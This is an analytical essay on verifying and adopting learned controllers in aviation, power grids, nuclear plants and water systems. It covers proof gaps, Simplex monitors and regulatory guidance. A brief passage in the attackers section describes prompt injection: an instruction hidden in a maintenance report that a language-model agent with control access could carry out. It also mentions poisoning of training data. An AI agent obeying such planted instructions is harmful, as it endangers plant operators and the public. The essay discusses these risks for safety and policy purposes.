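A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow, but 35 networks violated this property. The networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the team later judged the behaviour acceptable and the property wrong. A missing property is more dangerous, because a verification program cannot report violations of a property it was never given.

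The properties in the 2017 tests also concern one piece of advice at a time, while a collision depends on a sequence of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the sequence by starting from every possible near-collision (two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart) and working backwards one second at a time. If they could trace a path back to two aircraft beyond the system's range, the networks had failed to prevent a near-collision.

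Bak and Tran found such failures within about a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flew straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path and the networks turned it back. Random simulation was much worse at finding failures. When the two aircraft started at different heights, 150 million simulated encounters produced only about seven near-collisions. They didn't run the same check on the original table, so the failures may come from the table's logic or from the networks' imitation of it.

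Bak and Tran rounded the inputs to a grid so that a computer could try every combination. The rounded system was provably safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but the intended range started at 100. At 964 feet per second, they found a case in which the original networks led to a near-collision. They suggest that developers could build the rounding into the finished product. The network would then behave like a large lookup table, which this method can check whatever the network's size, usually with a small loss in performance. But the number of combinations grows so fast with each added input that the method works only for networks with few inputs.

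Even a proof about the whole sequence depends on the model of the aircraft. If the real aircraft turns more slowly than the model, the proof no longer applies. The safe set in a Simplex monitor depends on the model in the same way.

The last gap is that proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Two computers that add a network's terms in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that every verifier its authors know of may miss outputs that a deployed network can produce.

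This gap is probably the easiest to narrow for a controller. Developers can prove the property with a safety margin much larger than the rounding error, and keep the hardware and the order of the sums fixed. Mistakes in the verifiers are harder to dismiss. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-place program overall had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner had one. An assessor would want a second program to confirm each proof.

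In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues list formal proofs alongside evidence about requirements, data and performance. They don't say how much evidence each level of risk requires.

### Letting the learned system advise or set targets

A developer can also have the learned controller only recommend actions and let a person decide, as with the Collins altitude adviser and the first six months at Yokkaichi. The person then replaces the monitor, which works only if they have the time and knowledge to catch a wrong recommendation.

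In a supervisory design, the learned system sets targets and conventional loops carry them out. On the tank, the network might set the target level anywhere from 60% to 80% and move it by at most one point every ten minutes. A PID loop would still operate the valve. Even if the network fails completely, the worst it can do is set the wrong target within that range. Engineers can check the PID loop across the whole range with ordinary methods, and operators can still retune it.

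When there are several targets, limiting each one separately may not be enough. A reactor might be safe at 195 °C with plenty of cooling water and at 180 °C with little, but not at 195 °C with little. The engineers then have to limit the combination of temperature and cooling water.

The performance lost by limiting a learned controller to a supervisory role depends on where its gains come from. Most of the savings in the chiller trials came from choosing better settings every five minutes, so a supervisory role would sacrifice little of them. A racing drone gains from commanding its motors directly, and a slow supervisor could not reproduce that gain. Process plant operators mostly want better settings, so a supervisory role answers many of their objections with the least loss of performance.

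### Moving the burden to the monitor and the backup

A simple calculation partly supports the argument that run-time assurance removes any need to trust the network. Suppose a learned flight controller would make a fatal error once in 1,000 hours without protection. To meet aviation's billion-hour target, the monitor and backup may fail in at most one in a million such emergencies. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 million simulated emergencies without a failure. If each takes a minute, 1,000 computers could run them in about two days.

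If the network made a fatal error every hour, the monitor and backup could fail at most once in a billion emergencies, and the test would be a thousand times longer. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that run-time assurance does not replace confidence in the primary controller. The simulated emergencies must also be realistic, as in any accelerated testing.

The monitor and backup can be conventional code, which developers can trace to requirements in the usual way. If an aviation authority accepted that they were independent of the network, the network might qualify for a lower assurance level and avoid EASA's ban on learned software at the two strictest levels. But the monitor and backup would then have to meet the strictest level.

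The monitor and the backup controller can fail together with the network if all three rely on the same sensor. At the Buncefield fuel depot, a tank's level reading and its alarms shared a sensor in this way. The backup is also likely to take over in unusual conditions, after months without use. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis for a proposed formation flight, therefore calls for separate tests in which a scripted controller challenges the safety layer. It also keeps a human pilot ready to take over from both the network and the safety layer.

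A monitor can protect only against dangers it can measure. A sensor can measure the level in a tank, but detecting that a car is about to hit a pedestrian requires recognising the pedestrian. If that takes another neural network, the monitor has the same verification problem as the controller.

A plant that installs Simplex also has to pay to maintain two controllers and a monitor. If the learned controller would save €200,000 a year running full time, but the backup is in charge 30% of the time, the saving falls to about €140,000 before the extra maintenance costs. The operators of a plant with a good shutdown system may decide that this is too little to justify installing Simplex, even if they accept that the design is safe.

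### Where there is no safe fallback

Run-time assurance needs a state the machine can safely stay in. A car or a helicopter can often stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. In dense traffic, however, stopping may cause the accident it was meant to prevent. For example, a Waymo that stopped in a live freeway lane forced another driver to swerve.

Whether a safe state exists can depend on what engineers assume about other people. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres behind another. It can slow by 7 metres per second every second, so it needs about 64 metres to stop. If the car ahead might stop instantly, for example by hitting something, the following car is already outside its safe set. If the car ahead can only brake equally hard, the following car needs a gap of only about 15 metres to allow for a half-second reaction delay. The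 strict assumption would make busy freeways impossible to use, and the looser one will sometimes be wrong. The developer and regulator have to decide how much risk to allow, because a monitor can't determine which assumption is acceptable.

The same limit applies when the learned controller can do something the backup can't. If a learning flight controller can fly an aircraft that has lost a control surface and the conventional backup can't, switching to the backup would cause the crash the monitor is supposed to prevent.

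## What the record predicts for power grids, nuclear plants and water systems

The companies that run power grids, nuclear plants and waterworks now face the choice that chemical companies, aircraft makers and carmakers faced before them. A forecast based on those earlier industries has three steps:

1. Earlier industries mostly admitted learned control late, and first in minor roles.
2. They did so because trials could not rule out rare failures, approvers wanted designs they could trace, and conventional controllers already worked well.
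3. Infrastructure shares these causes, so it will admit learned control in the same way.

The record covers only a handful of industries, and their responses varied. Carmakers quickly put learned vision on the road, and building operators hardly resisted at all. The forecast therefore depends less on the number of past cases than on whether infrastructure shares the causes of resistance. It includes four predictions that recent facts could contradict.

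| Prediction | Reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before action | A person can reject a wrong recommendation | A learned system that commands equipment without an advisory period |
| Frozen models before online learning | Test results apply to the version tested | A controller that retrains itself in service |
| Low-hazard jobs first | They need less evidence | Learned emergency control before learned scheduling |
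| Faster entry where nobody has to approve | Makers need no accepted form of proof | Nuclear plants moving ahead of water utilities |

Almost any cautious organisation would begin by using a fixed version of a new tool, only for advice and in a low-risk job, so those predictions would only weakly support the argument if they came true. The prediction about approval is a harder test, because approval did not explain the differences between cars and process plants very well.

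### Power grids

A grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and automatic controls adjust power stations every few seconds. Dispatch software sets the output of each station every few minutes, while people oversee the system and decide which lines may be taken out for repair. The mandatory standards of NERC, the North American reliability body, require certified human operators in real-time control positions.

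Operators have adopted learned systems mainly for slower tasks such as planning, forecasting and dispatch. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, lists uses in operations and planning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports that two American utilities have saved $20 million by optimising dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour through better forecasting.

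California's grid operator, CAISO, uses agents built on language models every day to help review requests to take generators or lines out of service. Khuhro, whose company OATI supplies the system, describes it in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new requests a day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night the agents check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, flag anomalies and compare each request with past ones. Reviewers see the evidence and make the decision. Khuhro adds that control rooms should not continually retrain a model on the live grid, because they need results they can reproduce and validate.

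This fits the predictions about advice and frozen models, although the account comes from the vendor. But advice can turn into action without any formal change. Reviewing 700 requests in forty hours allows about three and a half minutes for each. If managers cut the review to ten hours because the agents seem reliable, reviewers would keep their final authority but have only about 51 seconds per request.

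Shenzhen, in southern China, comes closer to letting a learned system act. *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), describes a large AI model called Lingxi after its first year in the city's grid control centre. Lingxi checks a switching order in ten to twenty seconds, a task that took a dispatcher about 30 minutes. In 2026 the utility added it to the automatic restoration system, which reroutes power around a fault. Successful restorations on the 10-kilovolt network now take 1.5 minutes on average, over 95% less time than manual restoration.

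The newspaper does not report whether a dispatcher approves each restoration, but 1.5 minutes leaves little time to do so. Utilities have used conventional programs to restore power automatically for years, so it is unclear how much of the decision a learned model makes. The 10-kilovolt network supplies neighbourhoods rather than whole regions, which fits the prediction that learned controllers will get low-hazard jobs first. Lingxi's demand forecasts can also trigger requests to "virtual power plants", which are groups of car chargers, air conditioners and batteries that adjust their consumption together.

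Tesla's Autobidder is an older example of software acting without an operator. It has traded power from the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia for several years, and nobody approves each charge or discharge. It relies partly on machine-learned forecasts, and a bad forecast normally loses money.

*新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026) describes a proposal by a team led by Zhu Jizhong at South China University of Technology to introduce language-model agents into grid dispatch gradually. The team would begin with separate agents for tasks such as forecasting and accident analysis, then connect agents across several control desks, and finally let a hierarchy of agents coordinate the whole dispatch under human supervision. Every action would have to pass conventional checks, including the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single line or generator. The proposal follows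 the historical pattern, but its last stage would give the agents far more than an advisory role.

### When advice is not a minor role

Software that sorts alarms can be hazardous even if it controls nothing, because operators depend on it. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its operators did not realise for more than an hour that their lines were failing, and the blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people.

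Several organisations now want AI to sort alarms. EPRI (2026), an American research institute funded largely by utilities, offers a tool that ranks alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. In Shenzhen, Lingxi has cut the number of alarms that dispatchers monitor from 750 a day to fewer than 50. It hides about 700 a day, or 255,000 a year. If only one in 100,000 of those hidden alarms were important, dispatchers would miss two or three important alarms a year.

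Fewer alarms may still make the grid safer, since dispatchers miss alarms when there are too many. Unlike a controller's rare failures, a filter's mistakes are easy to measure, because engineers can check the hidden alarms the next day. If a year of checks found no mistakes, the rule of three would put the error rate below about one in 85,000.

### Nuclear plants

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts AI systems by how serious their failure would be and how independently they act.

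| | People can check the output first | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: most flexibility | Region 2: needs upkeep and controlled changes |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: for example, helping to design safety systems | Region 4: for example, optimised control and protection |

The scheme closely matches the predictions about advice and hazard. In region 4, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must be able to contain its failure. The regulators want designers to use the simplest suitable technology because its failures are easier to analyse, and they suggest pairing AI with a simple conventional system. They also warn that the same AI in several reactors could fail in all of them. Their paper is not a requirement or formal guidance, and one country's approval would not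 bind the others.

The regulators also show how a low-hazard use can affect safety indirectly. Suppose an AI system with no control over the reactor studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends fewer inspections. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and require its safety systems to act. If this happened once a year instead of once every two years, accidents that begin this way would be twice as frequent.

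The regulators are open to AI in some hazardous places. A robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box might damage the box, but it could spare workers a radiation dose, and the regulators accept that this benefit may be much larger than the risk.

Since that paper, regulators have mostly been preparing for AI. In June 2023 the American regulator, the NRC, began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides. The resulting report, from October 2024, found them generally sufficient for AI. This suggests that a lack of rules is not the main obstacle, though developers still have to supply evidence that satisfies them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR publishes findings of regulatory sandboxing to develop AI capability* (2026) describes British workshops where more than 20 people from ten organisations worked through four industry examples. The findings are not a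 formal regulatory position. An international group has also written a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). None of these exercises approved a learned controller for a commercial reactor.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment with PUR1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Researchers in Idaho first adjusted the reactor's power remotely through an automatic control loop that moved an auxiliary control rod. They then used a reinforcement-learning model to make the loop more autonomous. Nobody at the reactor moved the rod by hand, and the reactor's own safety systems could override any command.

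That result goes against a strict reading of "advice before action", because a learned system helped to control a reactor while regulators were still rehearsing how to assess AI for monitoring. But it fits the prediction about hazard, because PUR1 produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, against roughly 3 million kilowatts in a large commercial reactor. A more accurate prediction may be that learned systems advise before they act only where the hazard is high.

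Staffing costs may also push the nuclear industry towards automation. A hypothetical 5-megawatt reactor that runs for 8,000 hours a year and sells power at $100 per megawatt-hour earns $4 million a year. Ten operators at $200,000 each would cost half of that. On the same assumptions, 50 operators at a 1,000-megawatt plant would cost just over 1% of its revenue. Companies that want to build very small reactors therefore have a strong reason to run them without a full crew.

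The US government supports this goal. Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia aim to halve reactor development times and operating costs. POWER Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes the project as a first demonstration of an AI-driven autonomous reactor, though the plans keep people in the loop. As the three regulators point out, a reactor can run autonomously without a learned controller. Conventional automation would be easier to license, so pressure to cut staff won't necessarily lead plants to adopt learned control.

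### Water systems and industrial control

Waterworks differ from nuclear plants in two ways that should speed up the adoption of learned controllers. A town's storage tanks often hold many hours of supply, so staff can stop a faulty pump controller before anyone runs out of water. American water utilities also don't need the kind of regulatory approval for control software that nuclear plants do. Mistakes in treatment are more serious than mistakes in pumping, because a wrong chemical dose can reach customers before anyone notices.

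The most detailed official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine security agencies from seven countries wrote. CISA is the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, and operational technology is the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. WaterISAC passed the advice on to water utilities the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

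The agencies observe that plants typically use predictive models in the layers near the equipment and language models in the business layers, sometimes on data copied out of the plant. They advise owners to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds at which the plant stops relying on AI
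- send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network.

The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in these plants. This advice closely follows the historical pattern, but it is voluntary, so owners can ignore it. The agencies note that some modern local controllers already run small pre-trained models, for example to balance loads or maintain a safe state. Those models are frozen, as predicted, but some of them control equipment directly as well as giving advice.

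Frozen models may become less accurate over time. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023), a Canadian study, tested models that predicted sensor readings at a working drinking-water plant. A model that kept learning in service did better than one trained only on past data, because conditions at the plant kept changing. It made predictions but did not operate equipment, so the risk was small. A utility could get some of the same benefit by retraining a model each month and testing each version before use.

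If prior approval were the main obstacle, water utilities should be well ahead of nuclear plants in using learned control. Nobody seems to publish a count that would show whether they are. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and many have no engineer to look after even an ordinary controller. Slow adoption there would suggest that the obstacle is cost and staffing rather than regulators.

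### The EU's category for critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble cites a system that monitors water pressure as an example and excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

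The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The maker must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. For infrastructure, the maker generally assesses its own compliance. The regime is therefore closer to American self-certification of cars than to aircraft approval, although authorities can investigate and fine companies afterwards.

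An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and those for infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act largely exempts systems already in service by that date unless their design changes significantly. This gives utilities a reason to install a system early and then leave it alone, which favours frozen models but may also discourage improvements.

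The category also depends on what counts as a safety component. A learned system that schedules pumps to save electricity may fall outside it if its failure would endanger nobody. As in process plants, owners will therefore find it easiest to use learned systems for ordinary control and leave protection to conventional equipment.

### Institutions or competition

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI in general to follow this gradual course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety-critical work to change especially slowly, because organisations in those fields need evidence and regulators can demand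 it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but maintain that changes in people and organisations will determine the pace of transformation more than capability will. This would explain why a grid operator can have excellent software and still require a person to approve each outage.

Others expect competition to break the pattern. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies and governments will hand more and more work to AI because those that refuse will fall behind, even if most people would prefer a slower change. General-purpose agents strengthen this argument. The Yokkaichi controller needed its own simulator and months of preparation, whereas an agent that can read manuals and write code may start useful work at a new site within days.

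Agents could lower the cost of building models, which has long held back both MPC and learned control, but they do much less to supply the evidence an approver needs. A neural network that costs less to build is no easier to trace to requirements, and agents cannot shorten a year of operation on a real plant. Competitive pressure is also uneven. A battery owner who trades badly loses money to rivals every day, but many water utilities are local monopolies.

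CAISO's system supports part of each view. The agents went into daily use soon after the technology became practical, which fits the competitive view, but people kept the authority to approve outages, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A better test would be whether people keep that authority as the workload grows. If a large grid operator let agents switch transmission lines without approval within the next two or three years, that would be strong evidence against the institutional view. If operators still used agents only for advice into the 2030s, despite good results and rising demand, that would count against the competitive view.

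### Software that no certifier reviews

The historical record covers controllers that engineers knowingly installed, but language-model agents can influence a plant without becoming its controller. An engineer may ask one to write a control program, a maintenance planner may use one to decide which pump to inspect, and a manager may have one summarise a hazard study. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in 2024 that it would use generative AI to help staff search documents at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. A search tool doesn't need a reactor licence, but it could affect an engineering decision if it misses a document.

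AI can also enter these systems through suppliers. The agencies behind the 2025 guidance report that some industrial devices now come with AI built in, sometimes requiring an internet connection. They advise owners to ask for a full list of AI features and the ability to turn them off. Energy Central, an industry website, notes that NERC's cybersecurity standards mostly predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid it. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and found risk in their "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

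Existing reviews still catch much of this. If an agent writes a conventional control program, engineers can read it, trace it to requirements and test it in the usual way. A hazardous plant's management-of-change review applies no matter who wrote the program. The three nuclear regulators also point out that existing standards cover the software tools developers use to build safety systems.

The weak point is the reviewers' time. Suppose engineers at a utility make 1,000 changes a year to control programs, one change in 500 contains a dangerous error, and reviewers catch 90% of these errors. One gets through every five years. Now suppose agents make 10,000 changes a year at the same error rate as the engineers, and hurried reviewers catch only 70% of the errors. Six get through every year, 30 times as many as before.

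These numbers are invented, and agents may also help find errors. But the example shows the most serious gap in the historical forecast. An industry can keep learned controllers out for decades and still come to depend on learned software within a few years, and counting controllers would not reveal the change.

### Attackers and failures that spread

The failure rates in a safety case usually describe accidental failures. An attacker looks for the worst input and uses it at the worst time, so a million hours without a failure provide little assurance against an attack. In December 2015, attackers took over control systems at Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. In 2017, malware reached the safety shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. If one attacker can disable both the controller and its protection system,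 engineers can no longer multiply the two failure probabilities to estimate the chance that both fail.

Neither attack needed a learned controller, so conventional equipment is vulnerable too. With AI, an attacker might also corrupt the training data, or hide an instruction in a maintenance report that a language-model agent later reads (prompt injection). An agent that can only read copied data might then give bad advice, while one that can also change settings could carry out the attacker's instruction.

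Infrastructure failures can also spread further than those in most chemical plants. Suppose 25 grid areas each forecast demand with a typical error of 200 megawatts. If the errors are independent, many cancel out and the typical total error is √25 × 200, or 1,000 megawatts. If all 25 areas use the same learned model and it makes the same error everywhere, the total is 25 × 200, or 5,000 megawatts. The grid might then need several more large power stations in reserve, even if the shared model were somewhat more accurate in each area.

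Operators can reduce the risk of shared faults by using several different models, and conventional software can share faults too. Still, attackers and spreading failures are good reasons for grids and waterworks to be slower than chemical plants to give learned systems direct control. These dangers do little to slow the spread of AI in offices, where people may not think of it as part of the control system.

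### Why hurricane forecasters moved quickly

The US National Hurricane Center adopted AI far faster than the industries in this record. It has used AI models since June 2025, and AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that the center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. That model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Lowry (2026) found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September the model had predicted storms' paths up to 30% better at five days than the center's official forecasts that season.

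A bad hurricane forecast could leave people in a storm's path, but the center could still adopt an AI model quickly because of how forecasters use it. They compare it with several other models and write the official forecast themselves, usually with hours to think. A day or a few days later, they can measure each model's error against what the storm did. Issuing 20 forecasts for each of 15 storms would produce 300 scored results in one season, while a nuclear protection system might face only a few real demands in the same time.

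Explainability was no great obstacle because nobody had to understand the network's weights. Safety-minded organisations can adopt a learned model within a year or two when they can measure its mistakes and a person has time to correct them, which weakens the idea that they resist such models by temperament. The case doesn't show that the model will handle a kind of storm that occurs once in 50 years, which is one reason to keep running the physics-based models.

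Several grid tasks resemble hurricane forecasting because operators learn within a day how good their demand and wind forecasts were, and they can compare a learned forecast with a conventional one. CAISO is testing learned forecasts of spare capacity this way. Emergency control of a transmission network offers few scored examples and almost no time for a person to step in, so a good record in forecasting would be weak evidence for using learned controllers there.

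### The cost of delay and the cost of early failure

Waiting can also do harm, but the harm is harder to see than an accident because nobody investigates the deaths that a missing tool might have prevented. In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's president told Congress that North American demand for electricity is growing faster than supply and that the risk of long, serious disruptions is rising. Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power. Software that predicts a shortage earlier or restores supply faster could save lives.

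The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report to the British government, attributes part of the nuclear industry's cost and delay to a system that punishes failure but cannot reward success. An engineer who signs off on a new controller has the same incentives. Some caution in infrastructure therefore probably protects careers and institutions more than the public.

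Early failure can be much more expensive, though. Suppose a learned dispatch system saves a utility $20 million a year, and a blackout like the one in 2003 would cost $6 billion, which is within the official range of estimates for the United States. The saving is worthwhile only if the system raises the yearly chance of such a blackout by less than

$20 million ÷ $6 billion = 1 in 300

By the rule of three, the utility would need 900 years without such a blackout to show this from experience alone. It therefore needs an argument from the design, for example that conventional software checks every schedule against the N−1 rule before using it. If that check works, the utility can get most of the saving at little extra risk, and waiting several years would waste money. But no likely saving justifies the uncertainty if the learned system can bypass the check.

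A delay is also easier to reverse than an accident. A utility that waits two years loses two years of savings, while a serious nuclear accident can harm people for decades and turn public opinion against the technology. This favours caution for reactor protection and emergency grid control, but it is a poor reason to delay learned tools for forecasting, maintenance advice or pump scheduling within fixed limits, where mistakes are easy to find and correct. Caution about a new controller protects infrastructure owners only if they apply some of the same caution to the software that writes their programs and plans their maintenance.
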